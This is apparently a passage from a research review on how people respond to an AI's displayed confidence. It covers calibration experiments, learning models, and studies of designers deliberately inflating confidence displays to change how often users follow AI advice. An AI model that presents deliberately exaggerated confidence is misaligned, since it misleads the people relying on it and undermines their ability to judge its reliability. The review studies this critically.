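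The researchers call a single answer calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight of the AI's answers were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points after they saw calibrated answers (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points after they saw miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

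This does not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one, because every participant used the same AI and saw both kinds of answer. The 18-point difference mainly shows that people follow confident advice more than hesitant advice, which helps them when the AI is confident in right answers and hesitant about wrong ones, and hurts them when the reverse is true. The difference also combines the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence.

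The paper's two measures of bias can separate the faults. Automation bias covers puzzles that the participant had solved alone but the AI got wrong. It is the odds that she ended up wrong divided by the odds that she stayed right. Conservatism bias covers puzzles that she had got wrong alone but the AI got right. It is the odds that she stayed wrong divided by the odds that she ended up right. For both measures, a value of 1 means that the bad and good outcomes were equally common.

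These are ratios of odds, so a conservatism bias of 6 means between √6 (about 2.4) and 6 rejected corrections for each accepted one, depending on how common such puzzles were among those counted. The percentages below come from converting the published figures this way.

| Confidence shown | Automation bias | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Conservatism bias | Right advice rejected by people who were wrong |
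|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 32–40% | 0.53 | 35–42% |
| Medium | 0.07 | 7–21% | 1.44 | 55–59% |
| Low | 0.14 | 12–27% | 5.96 | 71–86% |

When the AI displayed high confidence, people were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Low confidence had a larger effect, about doubling the rate at which people rejected advice that would have corrected them.

Participants also had many more chances to be corrected than misled. If they got 26% of the puzzles right alone, about 74 of every hundred right answers from the AI could correct a mistake, while about 26 of every hundred wrong answers could replace a right one. Showing a hundred right answers with low confidence instead of high would lead to 21 to 38 fewer correct final answers, compared with 3 to 5 fewer from showing a hundred wrong answers with high confidence instead of low.

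Despite the paper's title, underconfidence seems to have done much more harm than overconfidence in this experiment. The estimate is rough because it uses the 26% from the pilot study, but it fits the main result. If half the answers in each set were right, the same figures predict gains of 18 to 22 points for calibrated answers and 1 to 5 points for miscalibrated ones.

The puzzles are a bigger source of doubt. Everyone saw the same twenty in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and the same level of confidence. Only a few puzzles had each combination of advice and confidence, so one unusually hard puzzle could distort a result, and testing more people wouldn't fix this. Fregosi and colleagues recommend randomising the order in future studies. Showing the same suggestion with high confidence to some people and low confidence to others would help even more.

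### Whether participants could have discovered the fault

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the miscalibration without being told. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the AI's help slightly more useful when its confidence was calibrated (2.21 vs. 2.09, p = .002).

The paper's description of the procedure mentions no feedback about which answers were right. Without feedback, participants could find out that the AI's confidence was misleading only by solving the puzzles themselves, which they usually couldn't do. The difference of 0.12 points may come from the few puzzles where participants could tell whether a suggestion made sense. The level of confidence displayed had a larger effect on the ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high-confidence answers and 1.87 for low-confidence ones (p < .001).

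The same caution applies to the paper's explanation of why people rejected right answers shown with low confidence. The researchers suggest that participants noticed a mismatch between the advice and its confidence and relied on their own judgement instead. But a person who believes the phrase "slightly confident" will also reject the advice, as the presumption of calibration predicts. The experiment therefore measures the harm a misleading display does while people still believe it. It can't show whether people would discover overconfidence or underconfidence sooner, or how they would react.

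### What each fault should cost

In all these experiments, a wrong final answer had the same consequences whether the participant had followed the AI or ignored it. Outside the laboratory, the consequences often differ. Dhuliawala and colleagues give the example of cancer screening, where a missed diagnosis does more harm than taking up a doctor's time.

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs L, and that checking an answer costs a smaller amount k and always reveals the truth. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average. The user should accept it without checking when

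$$(1-p)L < k, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1-\frac{k}{L}$$

A biased display does harm only when it puts the user on the wrong side of this threshold. If it shows too little confidence, she checks an answer she should have accepted, and her loss is k − (1 − p)L, which can't exceed k. If it shows too much, she accepts an answer she should have checked, and her loss is (1 − p)L − k, which can be as high as L − k.

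The table works through two cases, each with a bias of 20 points in either direction and a user who takes the display at face value:

| L | k | Threshold | Confidence shown | True chance | User's choice and its average cost | Cost of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 90% | 70% | Accepts: 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 70% | 90% | Checks: 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 95% | 75% | Accepts: 5 | 2 | 3 |
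| 20 | 2 | 90% | 75% | 95% | Checks: 2 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, overconfidence and underconfidence do equal harm when a wrong answer is five times as bad as having to check an answer, although the worst possible case is still worse for overconfidence. When a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a check, overconfidence does three times as much harm as underconfidence.

In a simpler form of the same result, the loss is L times the distance between the true chance and the threshold, whether the AI is overconfident or underconfident. But if the threshold is 90%, the true chance can be at most 10 points above it and as much as 90 points below it, so overconfidence can cause a larger loss.

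If checking costs more than half as much as an error, underconfidence can cost more than overconfidence. When an error costs L = 10 and a check costs k = 8, the threshold is 20%, and underconfidence can cost up to 8 while overconfidence can cost at most 2. This might be true of an AI that suggests titles for a photo album, where a bad title does little harm and looking up each photograph takes a long time. Imperfect checks also reduce the most that overconfidence can cost. With L = 20 and k = 2, that maximum falls from 18 to 8 if a check catches only half of the errors.

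Users who doubt an AI's answer often use their own instead of checking it. A user in this position should accept the AI's answer only when it is more likely to be right than hers. If she gets 26% of logic puzzles right, wrongly rejecting the AI's answer can lower her chance of being right by up to 74 points, while wrongly accepting it can lower that chance by at most 26. So it makes sense that underconfidence did more damage in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, overconfidence can do more damage.

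*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes a similar argument about community health workers. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the AI hasn't helped. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. This is a sound reason to worry more about overconfidence when existing care is good. But if her training would also lead to the wrong dose, rejecting the right answer harms the patient just as much. The patient is then no worse off than with no AI, but worse off than with an AI that showed its confidence accurately.

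High stakes justify more caution, but they don't make a confident error stronger evidence of bias. An error at 90% confidence suggests that the display is 20 points too high as strongly as a right answer at 10% suggests that it is 20 points too low. A user should therefore revise her opinion of the display equally in both cases. She can allow for the stakes by requiring a higher chance that an answer is right before she accepts it. If she also lowers her estimate of the AI's reliability because the error had serious consequences, she counts the stakes twice.

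### The fault that users may never see

The calculation so far leaves out how long each fault lasts. Underconfidence can go unnoticed for much longer than overconfidence, because people may never learn that an answer they rejected was right.

Imagine a translator who gets 70% of difficult legal terms right by herself. Her AI shows 60% confidence on suggestions that are right 90% of the time, so she ignores them and gets about 20 fewer terms right in every hundred. Because she never follows these suggestions, she doesn't learn how often they are right, even after a year. If she looked up ten of them in a specialist dictionary, she would find about nine right. An AI whose 60% answers were right 60% of the time would get at least nine of ten right less than 5% of the time.

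So users can discover that an AI is underconfident if they check its answers, but not if they ignore them. In the calculation above, a user who doubts an answer checks it and learns whether it was right. Her unnecessary checks take time, but they also give her the evidence she needs to stop making them.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) distinguishes full feedback, where people see the outcome whatever they decide, from partial feedback, where they don't always see it. Its main analysis assumes full feedback and leaves the harder question of how people can learn from AI confidence under partial feedback to future work. The betting game also gave full feedback, since participants learned whether the AI was right even when they had bet against it. That made underconfidence easier to discover than it would be for the translator. Jones and colleagues found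 that when people don't see outcomes, their reliance on an AI does not follow its accuracy at all.

Partial feedback can also make unjustified distrust permanent. If a calibrated AI happens to make a few confident errors early on, a user may stop following its advice. If she sees outcomes only when she follows it, she will miss the later correct answers that would have restored its record. In the betting game, people saw every outcome, and their bets still barely recovered. Ahn and colleagues found that participants came to rely on an AI more when they got feedback, but that feedback also covered every outcome, including those where participants had ignored the advice.

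Employers face the same problem when they use an algorithm to screen job applicants, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed. *Humble Machines* (2022) calls this the selective labels problem and suggests letting some rejected candidates back into the pool, then using their results to improve the rejection criteria. An AI's users could similarly check a random sample of the low-confidence answers they would normally ignore. The sample has to be random, because if they checked only the answers that looked promising, they would overestimate how often low-confidence answers are right.

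## Whether users learn to correct a biased display

A user who discovers that an AI's displayed confidence is biased can trust the AI less and follow it less often, whatever percentage it shows. Or she can use mental recalibration, adjusting the percentages to correct for the bias. Recalibration is better if the percentages still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because a user who distrusts them all equally loses that information.

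When the display is overconfident, both responses make her follow the AI less. The two can be told apart when the display is underconfident, because correcting for it means following the AI more.

### What a warning did

By this test, participants in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* who were warned that their AI was underconfident mostly responded with distrust. They trusted its answers less than people who received no warning, and gave lower ratings to its overall capability (4.3 out of 7 against 4.9, p = .002) and its confidence scores (4.3 against 4.9, p = .003). People warned about overconfidence also trusted the scores less (4.2 against 4.9, p = .001), but that could reflect either distrust or an attempt to correct for the bias.

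These participants had only ten photographs with feedback to work out a correction themselves. With longer experience, users might learn to correct for the display's bias, even though a warning didn't teach these participants to do so.

### Fifty answers with feedback

Li and Steyvers gave 200 people that longer experience in an experiment that Steyvers presented at a conference in July 2026 (MathPsych, *Human-AI Interaction*, 2026). In each of 50 rounds, participants saw how confident the AI was in an answer, predicted whether the answer was right, and then found out. The AI was right half the time.

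There were four displays: the "standard" one, one shifted up from it by 1 in log odds (overconfident), one shifted down by the same amount (underconfident), and a reversed one, in which high confidence was a sign of a wrong answer.

| Display | Correct predictions, start | Correct predictions, end |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

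People also improved with the standard display. Users of the overconfident display started only slightly above chance (50%). Users of the reversed display started below chance, presumably because they assumed that high confidence meant a correct answer.

The average for the reversed display combines two very different groups. About 44% of its users did not learn the pattern and got almost nothing from the display. The rest learned to read the confidence backwards. If the first group ended at roughly 50%, the second must have averaged about 84%, which is close to the final scores with the other two biased displays.

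### The learning model

To describe what people had learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a user's belief depends on two quantities. If the display shows confidence c, her perceived chance q that the answer is right follows from

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = b + w\,x, \qquad x = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept b is the user's baseline trust, which raises or lowers her belief in every answer. The slope w is her sensitivity to displayed confidence. A user who takes the display at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. If w = 0, she ignores the percentages, and if w is negative, she believes an answer less when its displayed confidence is higher.

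After each answer, she compares her belief with the outcome g, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference, g − q, is her prediction error, and she moves both quantities by a fraction α of it, the learning rate:

$$b_{new} = b + \alpha\,(g-q), \qquad w_{new} = w + \alpha\,(g-q)\,x$$

This is a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists developed in 1972 to explain conditioning. The error changes the slope more when the displayed confidence is far from 50%, because x is then further from zero.

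Suppose a user starts with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, with a learning rate of 0.18 for both. The AI shows 90% confidence (x = 2.197) and is wrong.

1. Her belief before the outcome has log odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, a perceived chance of 0.892.
2. Her prediction error is 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.

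| Confidence shown | Perceived chance before | Perceived chance after | If only baseline trust had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.892 | 0.765 | 0.876 |
| 50% | 0.646 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 10% | 0.286 | 0.425 | 0.254 |

After the error, the user's belief in answers shown at 90% falls, but her belief in answers shown at 10% rises, even though she hasn't seen any of those. She has learned from the error that the AI's confidence means less than she thought, so she treats low confidence as less of a warning. If the error had lowered only her baseline trust, she would have believed every answer a little less.

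### How people's beliefs changed

In the model, baseline trust at the first answer is about 0.6 with every display, and sensitivity is between 0.45 and 0.65. With a sensitivity of 0.55, a user would read "90%" as 86%, "50%" as 65% and "10%" as 35%. So people took high percentages nearly at face value but read low ones as much higher than displayed, and the presumption of calibration fits only the high ones. Jones and colleagues saw a similar pattern with chatbots that gave no percentages, where reliance tended to start high and fell only after evidence of errors.

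By the fiftieth answer, the estimates had changed a lot:

| Display | Baseline trust | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 → 0.27 | about 0.5 → 2.8 |
| Overconfident | 0.62 → −1.9 | about 0.5 → 2.8 |
| Underconfident | 0.57 → 2.5 | about 0.5 → 2.8 |
| Reversed | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.59 → −1.2 |

The underconfident display gives the clearest evidence that users mentally recalibrate. Its users came to trust the AI more, which general distrust can't explain. Users of the overconfident display lowered their baseline trust but paid more attention to the percentages. Only the people who failed to learn the reversed display came close to ignoring the percentages. Their sensitivity ended at 0.01, so they no longer associated high confidence with right answers but hadn't learned to associate it with wrong ones.

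### What the right correction was

A sensitivity of 2.8 means that people read high percentages as higher still and low ones as lower still, although the experiment labels this display overconfident. They were right to do so, because even the standard display was calibrated only on average.

Since half of the AI's answers were right, the true odds that an answer is right depend only on how much more often its displayed confidence occurs with right answers than with wrong ones. With the distributions that generated the standard display, this ratio is the displayed odds raised to the eighth power. The true log odds are therefore eight times the displayed ones:

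$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid c)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid c)} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{8}, \qquad \text{true log odds} = 8x$$

The confidence shown on the standard display was much too low for answers marked 55%, which were right about 83% of the time, and much too high for those marked 40%, which were right only about 4% of the time.

Adding 1 to the displayed log odds makes the true log odds of the overconfident display 8(x − 1). The best rule is then to predict "right" when the display shows more than 73% and "wrong" when it shows less. This table compares the true rates with the beliefs of a user who has the average estimated baseline trust and sensitivity:

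| Overconfident display shows | Answers actually right | Perceived chance, first answer | Perceived chance, last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 70% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 75% | 62% |
| 80% | 96% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 86% | 99% |

This display was overconfident on average, but underconfident at 80% and 90%. People therefore had to learn that 60% was a bad sign and 80% a very good one, rather than lower every figure, and they largely did. Their estimated final cut-off averaged about 66%, not far from the ideal 73%. For the underconfident display, it was about 29%, compared with an ideal of 27%.

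So people learned quite accurately where right answers began. They were less accurate about how likely an answer was to be right on either side of that point, with a sensitivity of 2.8, about a third of the ideal 8. This would hurt someone deciding how much to stake on an answer more than someone deciding only whether to accept it.

### Which outcomes people learned from

Li and Steyvers let the learning rates differ between right and wrong answers, and the estimates were far from equal:

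| Display | Quantity updated | Rate after a right answer | Rate after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Baseline trust | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Overconfident | Sensitivity | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | Baseline trust | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Underconfident | Sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.49 |

They conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal the bias. On this account, people quickly lose trust in an overconfident AI when they see it make a confident mistake, and they gain trust in an underconfident AI fastest when it is right.

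The rates for baseline trust fit this account, but the two very low rates for sensitivity may reflect the design. An ideal observer could judge 97% of the answers correctly from the displayed confidence. Combined with the factor of eight, this implies that the standard display typically showed about 70% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The overconfident display added 1 to the log odds, which raised these to about 87% and 53%. Wrong answers on that display therefore tended to have an x close to zero, where an error hardly changes the slope whatever the learning rate. The same applies to right answers on the underconfident display, where the confidence shown was typically about 47%. The data thus contain little information about either of the near-zero rates.

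The same calculation makes it doubtful that participants learned much from confident mistakes. Fewer than 1% of the wrong answers on the overconfident display would have shown confidence of 80% or more. Each participant saw about 25 wrong answers, so most never saw one with confidence that high. They learned mainly from wrong answers with middling confidence, which they had at first thought were more likely right than wrong.

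Among users of the reversed display, those who learned the pattern changed their sensitivity to the AI's confidence much faster than the others. The difference was larger after wrong answers (0.50 against 0.015) than after right ones (0.14 against 0.04). Both groups had started out believing that high confidence was a good sign, and they updated their baseline trust at similar rates, but the non-learners were slow to question what the AI's confidence meant.

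### A very clear signal

An ideal score of 97% corresponds to an AUC above 0.99, far higher than the AUCs of the language models that Yona and colleagues review. With a signal this clear, a user who sets her cut-off too high or too low makes many obvious mistakes, and she can learn from each one which way to move it.

The simulated assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) is a more realistic case. It shows a confidence c somewhere between 50% and 95%. The true chance of being right is a random value between 50% and c, with values near c the most likely, which makes it on average

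$$\frac{0.5 + 2c}{3}$$

The hidden chance that an answer is right varies from question to question, but a user sees only the displayed confidence and the outcome, so her best correction is still simply to subtract a third of the distance between the displayed figure and 50%. Answers shown at 95% are right 80% of the time, those shown at 80% are right 70% of the time, and those shown at 60% are right 57% of the time.

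Learning this rule from outcomes would be slow. The assistant's displayed confidence averages 72.5%, but its answers are right 65% of the time. By the method used earlier for a constant display, a user who kept a perfect tally would need more than 200 answers to detect the gap reliably. The displayed confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly (AUC about 0.61). A user with no answer of her own should accept every suggestion with or without the correction, since each is at least 50% likely to be right. The bias matters only when she has another option, such as her own judgement.

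### Users with an answer of their own

Li and Steyvers's participants judged only whether the AI was right. They couldn't see the question, so they had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Li and Steyvers list this among the study's limitations, along with the immediate feedback and the single short session.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants had their own answers as well as an adviser's. In the first, 46 people watched moving dots for half a second, marked the direction in which most seemed to move, and stated how sure they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, gave a final answer, and saw the true direction. They did this 54 times with each of seven advisers. One adviser was on average 20 points more confident than the participant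 and another was 20 points less confident, but both were just as accurate as the participant.

Participants partly corrected for how confident each adviser usually was, making about 40% of the ideal adjustment. Someone who corrected fully would judge each adviser's confidence against that adviser's own average, so 90% from an adviser that usually shows 90% wouldn't count as unusual certainty. At the same stated confidence, each extra 10 points in an adviser's average confidence (relative to the participant's own) lowered the weight participants gave its advice by 0.023. The ideal reduction, calculated with a statistical model that made the best use of the same information, was about 0.058.

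Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the gap, because people's use of advice had settled by about the eighteenth of the 54 rounds. Ignorance doesn't explain it either, since participants could estimate each adviser's average confidence reasonably well when asked. In the second experiment, 43 other people read each adviser's accuracy and average confidence, as well as their own, before they started. They also got feedback after every round, but weighed the advice no better overall than the first group (p = .47).

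Much of the difficulty came from people's attachment to their own answers. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so a sensible participant would usually have moved about halfway towards the advice. In the first experiment, participants moved only 36% of the way on average. They were also overconfident, averaging 69% confidence but only 46% accuracy. An adviser 20 points less confident than such a person would show about 49% and be close to calibrated, but its confidence would look low to her next to her own. To use its advice well, she would have to correct her own confidence as well as the adviser's.

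The partial correction left people's final accuracy only slightly below the best possible, which may be one reason they didn't correct further. The gap was 3 points with the more confident adviser, which could be due to chance, and 4 points with the less confident one. Users of Li and Steyvers's overconfident display, by contrast, had a strong reason to change because they got nearly half of their early predictions wrong.

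Users compare an AI's confidence with their own, which the AI can also influence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their own answers drifted towards the AI's stated confidence. Feedback after each question reduced the drift. A user whose confidence has risen to match an overconfident AI's will find it harder to notice that the AI's figures are too high.

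### Choosing between two advisers

People may also fail to correct a simple bias when they aren't answering the questions themselves. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 participants watched two fictional players, presented as people, guess which of two pictures showed an alien. In each of 120 rounds, participants saw both players' answers, their confidence and the correct picture. Every 30 rounds, they also saw a summary of accuracy and average confidence. They then made 60 bets without seeing the pictures or the results. The players disagreed on every bet, so participants had to choose which one to follow.

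In the main comparisons, the players were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was too confident or not confident enough by a constant amount. The researchers calculated how far apart the players' stated confidence should be before a participant switched from one to the other:

| Calibrated player's opponent | Confidence gap at which to switch, with full correction | Actual gap |
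|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | calibrated player about 15 points more confident | calibrated player about 4 points less confident |
| Overconfident | calibrated player about 15 points less confident | about 0 |
| Equally confident but less accurate | more accurate player about 15 points less confident | more accurate player about 15 points less confident |

In the control condition, shown in the last row, participants adjusted almost perfectly for a difference in accuracy, which shows that they understood the task. They did not adjust at all for a difference in confidence bias, and with an overconfident opponent they followed whoever was more confident on that bet, though individuals varied widely.

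When the calibrated player had an underconfident opponent, participants adjusted slightly in the wrong direction, favouring the calibrated player even when he was the less confident of the two. Asked whom they would rather work with in future, 77% chose the calibrated player. This looks more like general distrust of the underconfident player than correction for his bias. The penalty for underconfidence was also clearer here than in the experiments with witnesses and weight-guessing advisers.

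Several differences could explain why these people failed where Li and Steyvers's participants succeeded. They watched for 120 rounds without having to predict anything, so they had no errors of their own to learn from, and they got no feedback once they started betting. They also had to track two players at once, and they saw confidence as a position on a shaded scale rather than a percentage, which makes a constant bias harder to subtract. Not having to predict is the most likely reason, because learning in Li and Steyvers's model requires comparing a prediction with the outcome, and passive observers may never make a prediction.

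### Learning without outcomes

A user who never sees outcomes can still learn something about an adviser's reliability if she knows enough to form her own opinion. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people judged simple images with help from advisers who had the same average confidence. With or without feedback, they came to trust the advisers whose confidence tracked their accuracy. The paper's simulations show that counting how often an adviser agrees with you, and giving more weight to agreement when you are sure, can be a good substitute for knowing the right answers.

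However, this is evidence only that people can detect discrimination. The average confidence didn't vary between advisers, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would correct a bias, for example by taking 10 points off the stated confidence of an adviser who always claimed 10 points too much. Agreement is also a poor guide to that kind of bias, since it depends on the answers and not on the confidence stated with them.

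People who don't see outcomes may treat the AI's figures as a lesson in how confident to be. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a training exercise in which people estimated the probability that a blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. For the first 100 cells, they saw the true type after each estimate. In the next phase they saw an AI's prediction instead, either as a percentage or as a plain classification, with the suggestion that it might help them improve their own judgements. They had no way to find out in that phase that the AI's percentages were biased. According to the title, a miscalibrated AI can still improve people's calibration. This would make sense if learners move only part of the way towards the AI's figures, because an exaggerated figure could then bring them closer to the right one without their having corrected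 for the bias.

### A stable bias and a passing failure

People in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game got immediate feedback on every answer, as did people in Li and Steyvers's experiment, yet a few confident errors made the players bet less for the rest of the session. One reason the results differ is that Li and Steyvers's displays were biased in the same way throughout, so what users learned from the first 25 answers still helped them correct for the bias in the next 25. In the betting game, the confident errors stopped after a few questions, so anyone who had learned from them that high confidence meant a wrong answer had learned something false about the remaining questions.

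The learning rule predicts that such a false lesson should fade. In a simpler version of the rule, a user keeps one running estimate of how often high-confidence answers are right, and moves it 18% of the way towards each outcome. If her estimate starts at 95%, five errors in a row lower it to 35%. The 45 ordinary questions that followed in the betting game included about twelve answers shown with at least 70% confidence, all of them right, which would raise her estimate back to 94%.

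People's judgements of the answers recovered much as this rule predicts, but their bets did not, perhaps because they feared another sudden failure. A rule that tracks only the current bias can't represent that fear, because it has no value for how likely the AI is to change.

After five confident errors, a user can't yet tell whether the fault is lasting or passing, and the right response to one is wrong for the other. A user who learns quickly adapts sooner to a lasting bias but is misled more by a brief one.

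Updates to an AI create the same problem in reverse. Suppose a user has spent months with Li and Steyvers's overconfident display and has learned to reject answers shown with less than 66% confidence. The developer then removes the bias, which returns the display to the standard one. It now typically shows about 70% confidence for right answers, and roughly a third of them fall below her cut-off. Until she relearns the display, she will reject right answers that she would have accepted before the update.

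## Whether the gains from a deliberately inflated display survive repeated use

If people learn to correct an accidental bias in an AI's displayed confidence, they can also learn to correct one that a designer adds to help them. An inflated display might therefore improve decisions for a week and do nothing after a month. The best evidence that such a display works at all comes from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022). In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, they made an AI's advice look more confident than it was, and people who used it gave more accurate final answers.

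### How the inflated display worked

Each participant did one of four tasks, made up of 32 two-option questions. The tasks were to judge the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census details. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale between the two options, where the midpoint meant complete uncertainty and the ends meant certainty. A marker then showed the AI's answer and confidence on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer again. They earned more for being confident in a right answer and less for being confident in a wrong one.

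The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice, so its confidence was lower on hard questions than on easy ones. Its expected calibration error was 0.074, which Vodrahalli and colleagues describe as roughly calibrated. They told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never told them whether a particular answer was right.

They first used data from 246 people to model how people respond to this advice. People changed their answer only about half the time, so the model has two steps. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change her answer, and a second predicts how far she will move if she does. Both use her first answer, the advice, and personal details such as age and education. On new people, the first network had an AUC above 0.81, and the second explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

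The researchers then looked for the display that would give these simulated people the best final answers. If x is the log odds that the AI's recommended answer is right, according to its original confidence, the new display shows

$$\text{displayed log odds} = \alpha x + \beta$$

α stretches the AI's confidence and β adds a constant boost. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence doesn't change. With α = 1 and β = 1, an answer barely above 50% is shown at 73%, and one at 80% is shown at 92%. The adjustment doesn't change which answer the AI recommends. The best β was large, so even answers that were close to guesses looked fairly confident.

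### What it gained

To test the display, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the inflated confidence. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose on nearly all the tasks, and people changed their responses 3.3 percentage points more often. The researchers then tried the same display on 50 British people for each of two tasks:

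| Task | AI's accuracy | Effect on final accuracy | Effect on confidence in the right answer (scale −1 to 1) | Effect on share of responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 90% | +8.5 points | +0.150 | +10.1 points |
| Cities | 87% | +1.7 points | +0.140 | +16.9 points |
| Both | 89% | +5.2 points | +0.149 | +14.3 points |

With both countries combined, the improvement was significant for accuracy (p = .009) and far more so for confidence (p < .001).

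The result for confidence is less impressive than its p-value makes it look, because the measure counts confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Someone who is right 80% of the time would average 0.36 by reporting 80% confidence, but 0.60 by always claiming to be certain. An inflated display can therefore raise the score just by making people overconfident.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence, but its size is uncertain. In a follow-up with 100 people on the painting task, the researchers also tried two displays that showed the same confidence on every answer:

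| Display | People | Accuracy before and after advice | Gain, adjusted for people's first responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% → 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Inflated | 28 | 69.9% → 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% → 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% → 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The inflated display beat the original by 9.5 points after the adjustment, but by only 2.6 points in the raw figures.

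The constant displays did about as well as the inflated one, although they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 75% display was even underconfident, since the AI was right about 90% of the paintings. The original display may have put people off by showing low confidence in answers that were usually right, so exaggeration may not have been what helped. Each group had only about 25 people, so this explanation is tentative.

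Participants may also have underestimated the advice from the start. They heard that it was about 80% accurate, but the paper's appendix lists 90.1% for paintings and 87.5% for cities. If participants in the later tests read the same description, the inflated display partly made up for that understatement. An accurate description might have achieved some of the same gain, and users would have had no reason to stop believing it.

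### What has to be true for the gain to last

The argument for a lasting gain has four premises:

1. People underuse good advice.
2. Inflated confidence makes them use it more.
3. The extra use falls mostly on right advice.
4. Users do not change how they read the display.

People underused the AI's advice in these tasks, since they would have scored higher on all four by copying every answer it gave. The last column below estimates how often the AI is right when it disagrees with a person, assuming that the AI's errors and the person's are unrelated.

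| Task | People alone | People with original advice | AI alone | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 57% |

People don't always underuse AI, though. Jones and colleagues compared how often AI and humans persuaded people, and found that the AI succeeded 83% of the time and the humans 65%. If a chatbot already persuades people too easily, inflating its displayed confidence has no benefit.

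There is good evidence that inflated confidence increases use. Besides the results above, people in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* switched to the AI's answer more often when the displayed confidence was too high than when it matched the AI's accuracy.

The extra advice people follow is more likely to be right when the AI is much better than they are at the task. When the AI and the user disagree on the painting task, the AI is right about five times in six, while on the sarcasm task it is right closer to half the time. This explains why Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains for paintings and cities than for the other two tasks.

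In the experiment with the overconfident display, the AI was only about five percentage points more accurate than people choosing among three cities on their own. By the same rough method, ten extra switches to the AI's answer would correct five answers and spoil four. The actual result was worse, and the overconfident display reduced the benefit of advice. Inflating the AI's displayed confidence is therefore a poor idea when users are nearly as accurate as the AI, and even worse when they are experts.

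The model of human behaviour also predicts that people are most likely to change their response when the advice is confident and wrong. Most people start with the right answer, so the advice that contradicts them is usually confident and wrong. Inflating the displayed confidence still helped overall because wrong advice was rare.

### Whether users keep reading the display the same way

Vodrahalli and colleagues could not test the assumption that users keep reading the display as before, and they acknowledge that they treated each person as unchanging. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), even AI designs that account for human behaviour typically assume simple or static users, such as people who accept advice above a fixed threshold.

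The participants had little chance to discover the inflation because they never saw which answers were right. Even with feedback, 32 questions would have been too few to expose a moderate exaggeration. If an AI shows 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time, a user who keeps a perfect count of its right and wrong answers needs about 69 answers to detect the gap reliably.

Participants had one clue that the displayed confidence was inflated, because they were told the advice was about 80% accurate. Anyone who saw the marker at 97.5% on every question could have noticed the mismatch. The display still worked, so a general statement about accuracy may do little to make people discount the confidence they see.

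Outcomes are more effective. Li and Steyvers found that people largely learned to correct a biased display within fifty answers. Suppose a designer turns the true log odds x into displayed log odds y:

$$y = ax + b$$

The transformation that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested has this form, with a = α and b = β, if the original confidence was calibrated. A user who takes y at face value is overconfident in the AI. But suppose she learns from outcomes to multiply the displayed log odds by 1/a and add −b/a. Her belief then becomes

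$$-\frac{b}{a} + \frac{1}{a}(ax+b) = x$$

A user who has worked out the AI's original confidence from the inflated display will make the same decisions as she would with a calibrated one.

For example, let a = 1.5 and b = 0.5:

| True chance of being right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance shown | 75% | 85% | 93% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

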